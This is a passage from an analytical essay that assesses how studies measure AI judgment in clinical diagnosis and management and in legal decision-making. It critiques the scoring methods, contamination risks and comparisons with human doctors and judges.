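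The journal had published all these cases, so some may have been in the model's training data. The model's accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But those percentages imply that only about 34 cases were later ones, so the true drop could be anything from zero to more than 20 percentage points. The comparison makes it unlikely that the model was mostly reciting memorized answers, but memorization could still have raised its accuracy moderately.

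Twenty cases came from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme with virtual patients. Graders marked how well each respondent wrote up its reasoning at four stages of the case. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, while attending physicians got full marks on 28 of 80. Brodeur and colleagues also checked whether the lists from the earliest stage included the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous to overlook, such as a torn aorta in the man with chest pain. The model typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4. Its much higher scores for written reasoning therefore did not come with a clear advantage in avoiding the most dangerous omissions, though with only 18 usable cases the experiment could have missed a modest one.

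The management experiment is closest to the decisions the roofer's doctor faces. It used five cases based on real patients, questions about what to do next, and scoring rubrics that 25 physicians had helped develop. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 34% for doctors with ordinary resources such as reference works and web searches, and 41% for doctors who also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

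Another experiment used six unpublished diagnostic cases, so o1-preview could not have memorized them. Its median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary resources. The estimated advantage was 20 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 41 points.

The experiment on probabilities is the most direct test of weighing evidence. In an earlier study, 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease before and after a test result, and an expert panel had derived reference ranges from published research. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compares the practitioners' estimates with o1-preview's. For a patient with a positive stress test for heart disease, the reference range was 2% to 11%, the practitioners' median estimate was 70%,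 and o1-preview's was 10.9%. But for a patient with a positive test for a urinary infection, the reference range was 0% to 8.3%, the practitioners' median estimate was 80%, and o1-preview's was 90%.

Mistakes of that size can lead to the wrong treatment. If the treatment threshold were 10%, a doctor who accepted the reference range would not treat the patient, while one who believed the model, or most of the practitioners, would. The model errs in the same direction as the practitioners, so it may have learned the error from what doctors write. The preprint's title began with "Superhuman", but the title of the version published in Science omits the word.

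### Second opinions in an emergency department

The remaining experiment used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three stages, o1 and two attending physicians each read the notes available so far and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The first stage was triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

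| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is the strongest experiment of the six because the patients were real, the records were private, and the doctors and the model worked from the same notes. At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the better of the two physicians for 42. By admission, the difference had narrowed to two patients.

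The gap between the model and the physician may have narrowed because the notes increasingly contained the answer. According to the preprint, the material from admission included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. Both the model and the physician could have repeated that doctor's conclusion, so their similar performance at that stage is weak evidence that they would have diagnosed equally well without it.

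The physicians who marked the lists could seldom tell which came from an AI system. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. To hide the source, the researchers had software rewrite every list in the same format and spell out abbreviations. Brodeur and colleagues report that the first marker's guesses were right 15.2% of the time. This seems to be a share of all the lists, in which case only about 1.2% were wrong guesses, the marker was right in more than nine of every ten guesses, and the identification ratio is 0.14. The other marker's ratio was close to zero. A preference for or against machines could therefore have affected some marks, though probably too few to produce the whole gap at triage.

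A short list of diseases in a standard format gives a judge little evidence of the reasoning behind it, since two doctors might both write "pneumonia" for very different reasons. Blinding the judges was a good precaution against bias, but it is a much weaker test than an imitation game in which specialists question the respondent.

The experiment has two further limits as a test of judgment. First, the researchers included only patients who had been admitted to the hospital, so the results don't show how well o1 would decide who can safely go home, which is one of the hardest parts of an emergency doctor's job. Second, nobody acted on the lists. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release claiming that the model had beaten doctors in "emergency room decisions".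 He pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, without managing a patient or deciding anything in real time. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point and call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Whether long lists explain the scores

The 89% and 34% figures from the management cases attracted the most attention. Allen Li, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that they mostly measure how many things a respondent mentions. For example, a question about a patient who is losing weight without trying offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does asking whether the patient has enough to eat, and respondents lose no points for suggesting an unnecessary test.

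Suppose a rubric has 20 items worth one point each. A doctor orders seven tests, all of them on the rubric, and scores 35%. A model orders 40 tests, 18 of them on the rubric, and scores 90%. If graders deducted half a point for each test not on the rubric, the model would lose 11 points and also score 35%.

Unnecessary tests can harm real patients. In one of the conference cases, the patient had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy if other findings suggested leukaemia, and the graders still rated the plan helpful. If each of 30 tests gave a false positive 5% of the time, independently of the others, a patient with none of the diseases would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Nearly all false alarms cause worry, and some result in biopsies.

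Li's objection is sound for the management rubric, but it does not explain all of the model's success. GPT-4 could have gained from long lists too, and it scored 42% on the same cases. On 101 of the conference cases, o1-preview also ranked the right diagnosis first more often than a group of physicians did, and adding diagnoses further down a list cannot improve that figure. In the emergency experiment, nobody could list more than five diagnoses, although a physician who listed only two would still have been at a disadvantage.

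Li also thinks the model's advantage was small or absent wherever the scoring rewarded focus. He cites the six unreleased cases, where the difference was not statistically significant. But the estimated difference was 20 points, and an experiment with six cases can easily fail to confirm a large advantage, so this result is weak evidence for either side.

His other objection is that in five of the six experiments, the doctors' scores came from earlier studies with different graders, some of them done years before. Graders may have been stricter in one study than in another, and doctors who volunteer for research may not write as fully as they would for a patient. This makes the exact size of the gaps between the doctors' scores and the model's unreliable. The objection does not apply to the emergency experiment, in which the doctors and the model worked on the same patients and the same people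 graded both.

The 89% score is good evidence that o1-preview identified most of the actions that experts considered worthwhile, and more of them than the doctors wrote down. But it is poor evidence that the model chose well among those actions, which is mostly what a doctor who has limited time with a patient must do.

### A study that seemed to find the opposite

Two and a half weeks before the Science paper, JAMA Network Open published the Mass General Brigham study of 21 models. According to the press release, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the facts, but failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The Science paper could be read as showing that language models are better than doctors at listing possible diagnoses, and the Mass General Brigham study as showing that they usually fail at it.

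Most of the contradiction comes from the scoring. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) used 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette gives the patient's history, examination and laboratory results, with questions posed step by step. The questions about the differential diagnosis list several conditions, and the reader selects all that apply. The models answered in their own words, and a medical student matched each answer to the options. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

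Under that rule, a respondent can know a lot and still nearly always fail. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right on about 18% of questions (0.75<sup>6</sup>). A doctor who judged 90% of options correctly would get all six right only 53% of the time. The real results fit this pattern. Peter Attia MD reads the paper's charts as showing that the models earned about 75% on the differential when partial credit counted. This kind of failure is less likely on questions about the final diagnosis, which usually require fewer selections.

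Listing more diagnoses can help a model under Brodeur and colleagues' scoring method but make it fail under Rao and colleagues' method. Suppose the answer key for the man with chest pain says that a doctor should consider a heart attack, a torn aorta and a clot in the lung, and a model lists all three plus pneumonia. If he turns out to have a torn aorta, the model gets full marks by Brodeur and colleagues' method because its list includes the right diagnosis. It fails by Rao and colleagues' method because pneumonia is not on the key.

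The studies also used different standards of correctness. Brodeur and colleagues compared the lists with what the patient turned out to have. Rao and colleagues used a key of what a careful doctor should consider at that point, which is closer to the auditing standard's test of judgment. A doctor who considered a torn aorta and ruled it out with a scan judged well, even if the patient only had a strained muscle. But the key has to be right, and 29 vignettes written by one publisher's experts leave little room for reasonable disagreement.

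Rao and colleagues switched off optional reasoning settings, while Li reports that Brodeur and colleagues ran their model at high effort. Models designed for reasoning still averaged 0.76 in Rao's study, against 0.67 for the others, on a combined score where 1 is perfect. The vignettes were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as premature closure, which means settling on one answer while others are still possible. Their failure rate cannot establish this because it counts a model that stopped at one diagnosis the same as a model that named one too many. The study also did not include doctors, who might fail most of these questions as well, so it provides no basis for the remark by its corresponding author, Marc Succi, that differential diagnosis belongs to an "art of medicine" that AI cannot currently replicate.

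The study gives some evidence that models are weak at the start of a case, because they did worse on the differential than on final diagnosis even with partial credit. In McCoy's concordance tests, models showed a related weakness, giving too much weight to irrelevant facts. But both studies used scoring rules that severely penalize certain habits of answering. A fairer rule for a differential would penalize each unnecessary diagnosis lightly and each omission of a dangerous one heavily.

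### Systems that have to ask

In all these experiments, someone had already gathered the facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 of the New England Journal of Medicine's conference cases into diagnostic exercises in which the system had to gather the facts itself.

1. The doctor or the AI system reads a short summary of the case.
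2. It asks a question or orders a test.
3. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only if the request specifically calls for it.
4. The doctor or system continues until it commits to a diagnosis. The researchers score the diagnosis and add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the tests expected to give the most information for their cost. In a 2025 preprint, its diagnoses were correct 80% of the time, compared with 20% for generalist physicians.

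Science published the final version in October 2026, and Microsoft announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). In this version, MAI-DxO reached 83%. *Better than a doctor* (Park, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that doctors reached 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and web searches. Access to references accounts for 14 points of the 61-point gap. Doctors look things up at work, so 36% is the fairer comparison.

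The comparison still favors the system. Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would send cases this hard to a specialist or a team. The journal also selects its conference cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist may see nothing like them in a career. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%. This result is more important because generalists do treat such patients, and the system could not have achieved it by remembering famous cases from a journal.

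The costs in the preprint also bear on Li's objection. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that MAI-DxO, which was built to take cost into account, spent 20% less on tests and visits than the physicians did and was right far more often. It also spent 70% less than o3, the OpenAI model inside it, spent when working alone. For every $100 the physicians spent, MAI-DxO spent $80 and o3 alone spent about $267. On its own, o3 did order too much, as Li suspected of o1-preview. But designers can correct over-ordering, so it does not show that the underlying model cannot tell a useful test from a useless one.

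This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can decide what to find out next, which is part of knowing when to ask. The evidence is limited by the design of the game, in which the gatekeeper answers every question immediately, accurately, and in medical language. The man with chest pain might say the pain was "sort of everywhere", and he might die while the panel was debating. Money is also a poor measure of harm, since a painful test can cost less than a harmless scan. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients.

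### Harmful advice and repeated visits

A correct diagnosis can still lead to harmful treatment. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The evaluation penalized models for recommending dangerous actions and for failing to recommend essential ones.

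The worst models gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the serious errors were omissions, so even models that list many possible actions can apparently leave out the most important one. This fits the Healer cases, where o1-preview wrote excellent notes but had no clear advantage on cannot-miss diagnoses. The best models were still about ten percentage points safer than the generalist physicians who took the same test. Scores on other benchmarks predicted safety only moderately well, so a hospital could not rely on them to choose a safe model.

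Wu and colleagues' scoring is better suited to judgment than an additive rubric because it puts a value on what each action would do to the patient. This value corresponds to the payoff in Agrawal and colleagues' account of a decision. But the specialists supplied the values by rating actions for a patient on paper, so they could not ask whether the patient would rather risk a clot than a bleed.

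Treating a long illness also requires revising the plan as new information comes in. Liévin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, tested a Google system called AMIE over several visits. Actors played patients in 100 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 21 primary care doctors by text chat. At later visits, the actors reported new symptoms, test results or reactions to treatment. Specialists rated AMIE's management as at least as good as the doctors', and its choice of treatments and tests as more precise.

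This is some of the better evidence on updating, because the respondent had to revise its own earlier plan instead of answering one question. But text chat suits a language model and is an unfamiliar way for most doctors to work. The scenarios were also based on clinical guidelines that AMIE could consult, and specialists gave credit for following them. Applying rules to a changing case takes judgment, as Kant's stumbling physician shows, and the test measured how well AMIE did this, but not whether it would notice a patient whom the guidelines did not fit.

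### From vignettes to patients

Vignettes leave out most of what makes a patient difficult to assess. Brodeur and colleagues warn that clinicians had carefully cleaned up many of their cases, and that scores may be lower on the messy records of ordinary practice. They add that doctors use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds, while the experiments used only text. The person who wrote "severe tearing pain" in the man's notes had already listened to him, left out much of what he said and chosen how to describe the pain.

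*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models help people assess medical problems. About 1,300 members of the British public read short medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time when they received the full scenarios directly. Participants who consulted the same models identified one less than 35% of the time, and did no better than the control group.

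Some participants left out important facts, and some received the right suggestion but did not act on it. The models' medical knowledge was hardly the problem in either case. A good doctor would have asked for the missing facts and checked that the patient had understood. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. But the gap is so large that no vignette score can replace a test with the people who will use the system.

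Doctors can also fail to make good use of a model's advice. In the study behind the six unreleased cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of doctors who could not. Those with access apparently often overruled the model or asked it the wrong questions. A test of the model alone would greatly overstate how much it helps in a clinic, at least until doctors learn to use it. Such a test could also understate the benefit in other cases, since a doctor may catch the model's mistakes.

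Few studies have followed real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest, covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool based on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit and alerted them only when it found a possible problem. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

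These were ordinary patients with ordinary complaints, so the study avoids most of the problems with vignettes. The tool also had to decide when to interrupt, since clinicians soon ignore a system that raises the alarm over everything. But the reviewers judged the records, not the patients, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. A slightly smaller share of patients later said they did not feel better when the tool was used, but chance could explain the difference. The results support the claim that a model can improve a clinician's judgment, but they do not show how the model would decide alone, because a clinician made every decision.

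Microsoft has a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, covering emergency and hospital care. Park reported in October 2026 that it had begun, while EconoTimes described it as planned. The study would add much to the evidence from simulations only if it recorded what happened to the patients as well as how often the system named the right disease.

### Which marks these tests reach

Of the five marks, weighing incomplete evidence has the strongest support, at least when the aim is a diagnosis. Old models matched or beat doctors on private emergency records, and a newer system did so while choosing its own tests. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain these results, because nobody had written about the patients. The estimates for urinary infection show that a system can name diseases well and still be badly wrong about how probable they are.

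Medical evaluations provide good evidence for one part of knowing when to ask, which is choosing the next question or test. They have paid much less attention to deferring and refusing. In Wu and colleagues' cases, a human doctor had already decided to consult a specialist before the case reached a model. Most of the other evaluations required an answer, so a model that would never say a case was beyond its ability was not penalized.

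The ability to notice which facts matter is harder to assess, because someone has usually selected them already. The model o1 did well with short triage notes, but a nurse had chosen what to include. MAI-DxO had to find the relevant facts by questioning a gatekeeper that had all of them. The experiment with the British public is the clearest case in which the facts came from people who did not know which ones mattered, and the models helped little there.

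The o1-preview model explained its reasons in writing better than attending physicians did, but these studies have no data on whether those reasons were the ones behind its answers. A score also cannot show that a system is accountable for its decisions.

Medical evaluations have hardly tested whether an AI system can recognise when a rule should not be followed. Answer keys and rubrics record what experts generally recommend, and AMIE's graders gave credit for keeping to guidelines. A model or doctor who departed from a guideline for a good reason would often lose marks. To test this ability, an evaluator would need cases in which following the usual recommendation would defeat its purpose, mixed with cases that look exceptional but where the recommendation still applies.

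The tests have also hardly examined how much an outcome matters to a particular patient. None of these studies tested whether a model would discover that the roofer had watched his father die of a bleed, and change its advice as a result. Such a test would not be hard to build. Two actors could play men with the same risk of a new clot who differ only in how much they fear a bleed, so that one should continue the drug and the other should stop. Neither would mention his fear unless the doctor or the model asked.

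## What legal evaluations have shown

Anyone who tests an AI system on hard legal questions needs a stand-in for the right answer. A doctor who suspects a torn aorta can usually find out within hours whether she was right. The lawyer with the late accounts has no such way to check whether two years of toleration lost her client the buyout. If the case goes to court, she learns what that court thinks, but an appeal court may disagree, and good judges can read the same agreement differently.

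One stand-in is what a court later decides. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, forecast every case argued on its merits in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. The Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, so a forecaster who always predicts "reversed" scores well, just as one who always predicted "violation" did in the European human rights cases. Even perfect forecasts would show only that a model can predict what judges decide, including their mistakes.

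Another stand-in for the right answer is the average of many judges' answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' sentences with those of 123 retired judges in two invented cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. These results do not show that the models are closer to any plausible right answer, although the paper infers that they are. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model always gives 5. The model is one year from the average of 6, while the judges are 1.3 years from it on average. If the right sentence was 8 years, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by two on average. Consistency still has value in sentencing, because two people who did the same thing should not serve different terms because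 they had different judges.

### Rules, standards and hunches

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A rule is easier to predict and apply than a standard, but it catches some cases its makers never had in mind. Standards can fit each case better but leave more for somebody to decide.

Legal formalism means deciding cases strictly by the stated rules, whatever the other merits of the case. The legal realists, an American movement of the early twentieth century, doubted that judges worked this way. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, described his own practice in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). In a hard case he would go through all the material, brood over it and wait for a hunch, a flash of understanding about how to decide. Afterwards he worked out the legal reasoning for his written opinion, to justify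 the hunch to himself and his critics.

Hutcheson's hunch resembles the recognition that Klein and colleagues found in fire officers. But an officer sees within minutes whether the floor collapses, while a judge may never learn whether a decision was good. Shanteau's review, as Kahneman and Klein report it, listed court judges among the professionals whose experience does not reliably turn into skill. A judge's hunch may therefore reflect wisdom gained over decades or only unexamined habit. Two experiments with federal judges are relevant to this question.

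### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. The case was a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the briefs were invented and focused on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal point, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a weak precedent.

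The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which the judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors who heard about the design had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and questions of policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like. This is consistent with Hutcheson's view that judges decide by hunch and find legal reasons afterward.

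Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but the defendant's character did not, as with the law students in the experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, by telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had Claude write and then lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. It concludes that formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. A handful of prompts to one model cannot show that, since different training might have made a model with the same architecture more lenient.

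The experiment had 31 judges, so only 15 or 16 judged each defendant. If "45 percent" means percentage points, the true difference could be between about 15 and 75 points. The experiment could also have missed an effect of precedent as large as 30 points, so it does not show that judges ignore precedent.

The precedent was also weak by design. A careful judge would presumably give it some weight but not let it settle the case. GPT-4o may have given it too much weight, much as the models in McCoy's concordance tests treated red herrings as significant. Posner and Saran call the model a "formalist judge", which does not account for this possibility.

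### A car accident and two states' laws

The other experiment began with *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented claim about a car accident. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, because the accident happened in one of these states and both parties lived in the other. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others it sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That is usually the parties' home state if they live in the same one. The choice affected the damages, because one state's law capped them. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

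In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. The model applied the governing law every time, while the judges had done so 52% of the time.

The judges did about as well as chance, but they were probably not guessing. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reports that many of them awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. If the law required a cap in half the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would have followed it half the time. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann add that judges who should have applied the standard tended to decide by the place-of-accident rule, which prevailed across America before the 1960s. A judge who applied that rule without noticing that South Dakota had abandoned it was recalling a familiar pattern, much as the 20 language models did when they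 advised the apocalypse survivor to switch boxes.

GPT-5's perfect record is less comparable to the results from 61 judges than it sounds, because running one model many times is closer to asking one judge the same question repeatedly than to asking many judges. The original study had also been public for years, so the problem and its intended answer may have been in GPT-5's training data. Still, the problem is not hard for anyone who knows the doctrine, and there is little reason to doubt that a leading model can apply it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists choosing the right legal framework across jurisdictions among the core requirements for an AI judge. GPT-5 met that requirement here, but on a case that had already been reduced to a choice between two laws.

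### Error or wisdom?

In a Washington Post column excerpted by the University of Chicago Law School, the columnist wrote that the war-crimes results showed the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom", or perhaps both.

Posner and Saran lean towards seeing the judges' apparent weakness as wisdom. In passages quoted by Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, they argue that it is a strength because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and conclude that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

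The argument that an AI system judges poorly because it agrees with students is weak, since students can be right. Experienced judges may well be better than students at running a trial or spotting a lying witness and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm.

The argument about departing from rules is better, but it fits the results badly. The judges in the war-crimes case could have said that the defendant's character was a good reason to depart from precedent, but none did. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner described a gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them. He called the justifications the "official story" of law and noted that models learn only from that story. That gap may explain why the judges did not state their motives, but it does not show that the motives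 were good.

In the accident case, wisdom could explain some of the judges' departures from the law. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure as an error, but in a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, Posner and Saran concede that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. Discretion can't explain departures from Wyoming's rule, which requires only that the judge identify where the accident happened. Judges departed from that rule too, and the difference between their results under the rule and the standard was not statistically significant. Sympathy doesn't explain the departures either, since Klerman and Spamann found no effect of it this time. Some judges may have thought caps on damages unjust. But Norton, asked what she does when the law compels a bad result, says she is bound by it and will "hold my nose and do it", while perhaps urging the higher court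 to reconsider. A judge who quietly ignores the cap fails to do part of the job, which is to state the objection openly so that others can answer it.

So the judges probably made many plain errors. This doesn't show that GPT-4o and GPT-5 have better judgment, because neither experiment gave the models a good reason to depart from a rule. A defendant's likeability is irrelevant, so a respondent who ignores it passes the invariance half of an altered-case test. In the accident case, GPT-5 also passed the other half by switching laws whenever the court's location or the place of the accident required it, but both halves tested only whether it followed the law.

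An experiment could present three versions of the late accounts, only one of which gives a good reason to depart from the rule. In the plain version, the brother is simply nine days late. In the sympathetic version, he is also a devoted son who has had a hard year. In the exceptional version, his sister asked the accountant to hold the figures back, so enforcing the deadline would reward her for causing the delay. A separate panel would decide in advance whether the deadline should be enforced in each version. The designers would need exceptions less well covered by existing doctrine than this one, because a model could otherwise look them up. Someone with good judgment would depart from the deadline only in the exceptional version. Someone swayed by sympathy would also depart from it in the sympathetic version, and a rigid formalist would never depart from it.

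The judges could help sort errors from deliberate departures. After they decided the accident case, the researchers could give each judge a clerk's note stating the governing rule and a chance to change the decision. A judge who had misread the law would change it, and one who had departed from the law on purpose would not. In the war-crimes case, the researchers could show judges both defendants and ask whether the difference between them should matter. Judges who said no would have identified their own mistake.

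### When a word has no settled meaning

Unlike the accident case, which had settled law to apply, many disputes depend on an ordinary word whose application is unsettled. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, heard a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked a language model, found its answer helpful, and disclosed this in a separate opinion, although the court decided the case on another ground.

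Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested models on questions of this kind and found that their readings were unstable and differed from those of ordinary people. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, re-examined published examples of models interpreting contracts and statutes and found the results brittle. They describe a reliability gap, in which a small change to the question or the system can flip the answer, so a single response is about as informative as a survey of one person. They also describe an epistemic gap, which would remain even if the answers were stable. The answers might still measure the wrong thing, just as a rigorous survey about the temperature of the sun measures what people think the temperature is.

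These findings are compatible with GPT-5's perfect consistency because the tasks differed. GPT-5 found the answer every time when legal doctrine supplied one, whereas models' answers varied on whether a trampoline is landscaping, which doctrine doesn't settle. This is an example of Kant's regress, since an insurance policy can cover landscaping but someone must still decide what counts as landscaping. On this evidence, models were most reliable in the cases that needed the least judgment. Newer models may be more consistent, and people would also disagree about the trampoline. A fair comparison would ask the same people each question in several wordings and measure how often they contradict themselves.

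Some formalists would be satisfied with consistent rulings. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2025) imagines a new country in which a language model called Judge.AI applies every statute. Citizens can ask it in advance whether an act is legal, and its answer binds the court. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, must welcome this because their real aim is predictability. He calls anyone who objects on grounds of justice a moralist, and argues that moralists need a complete account of the objective good.

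Kieffaber asks readers to assume that the machine works, which means assuming that neither gap exists. Predictability is also easier to achieve than he suggests. An official could toss a coin for every disputed word and publish the results, and citizens would know how the law applied to them. A textualist would want the published answer to match what the words mean, and checking that requires something other than the machine's consistency with itself. People can also see that a deadline should not reward the person who caused the delay without having a complete theory of the good.

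### Judging by persuasion

If no answer key exists, experts could read what the machine writes and say whether it convinces them. Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A computer and, say, ten average performers in a field each carry out ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing who did what. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average performer, because the people it would replace are not perfect. For a seat on the Supreme Court, the computer would be compared with respected appeal judges rather than the average trial judge.

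Volokh wants the panel to judge legal work by whether it persuades. This test clearly suits lawyers' briefs, since clients pay for persuasion. He argues that it also suits judges' opinions. A program that can write persuasive briefs can write one for each possible result in a case. If it can also tell which is the most persuasive, it can adopt that result and publish the brief as its opinion. Readers who are persuaded by the opinion have thereby concluded that the result is correct, so asking them separately whether it is correct would add nothing. Asking whether it is wise or compassionate would only single out qualities that already help to persuade them. Volokh exempts findings of fact, which need a different test.

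A recent study ran something close to this contest for law teaching. According to Stanford University (2026), 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between answers to students' contract law questions, some written by other professors and some by AI. They strongly preferred the AI answers. Salinas and colleagues (2026) report that the professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their peers' answers. The lower rate of flags is stronger evidence than the preference, because an expert looking for harm is less likely to reward polish. The models met Volokh's criterion, at least as tutors. However, a tutor's answer does not commit anyone to a lawsuit, and the professors who wrote the human answers may have taken less care than they would for a paying client.

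The main objection to Volokh is that persuasive text can be wrong. Grimmelmann and colleagues think experiments with AI-written opinions have shown that a system can produce "persuasive, law-like rhetoric" without doing the legal reasoning. Volokh could answer that the same is true of lawyers, and that a panel of experts is harder to fool than the public. An exam in Poland showed that how hard a panel is to fool depends on how closely it reads.

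### The Polish appeal chamber

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 membership exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. Candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' relevant experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions that test their knowledge, then write a judgment in an invented case. All three models could search statutes and earlier rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

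In the knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74 out of 100 and Bielik 70. Claude was too slow to finish, and 20 of the 30 answers it submitted were correct. The pass mark for the written judgment was 50 out of 100. The table compares the official committee's marks for the three judgments with those of GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Model | Examining committee | GPT-4o as grader |
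|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

All three judgments also contained errors serious enough to disqualify a candidate. None earned any points for its use of legal provisions, and at least one cited an article that does not exist. The committee complained that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case. Claude reached a largely correct result through faulty reasoning and earned few points for it, because the exam gives more weight to applying the law properly than to the outcome.

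Bielik scored nearly as high as GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge but wrote a far worse judgment, so the test score was a poor guide to the ability the chamber needed. GPT-4.1 was over 97% accurate at extracting formal details from earlier cases, such as dates, fees and whether an appeal arrived on time, but it could still fail to identify what the dispute was about.

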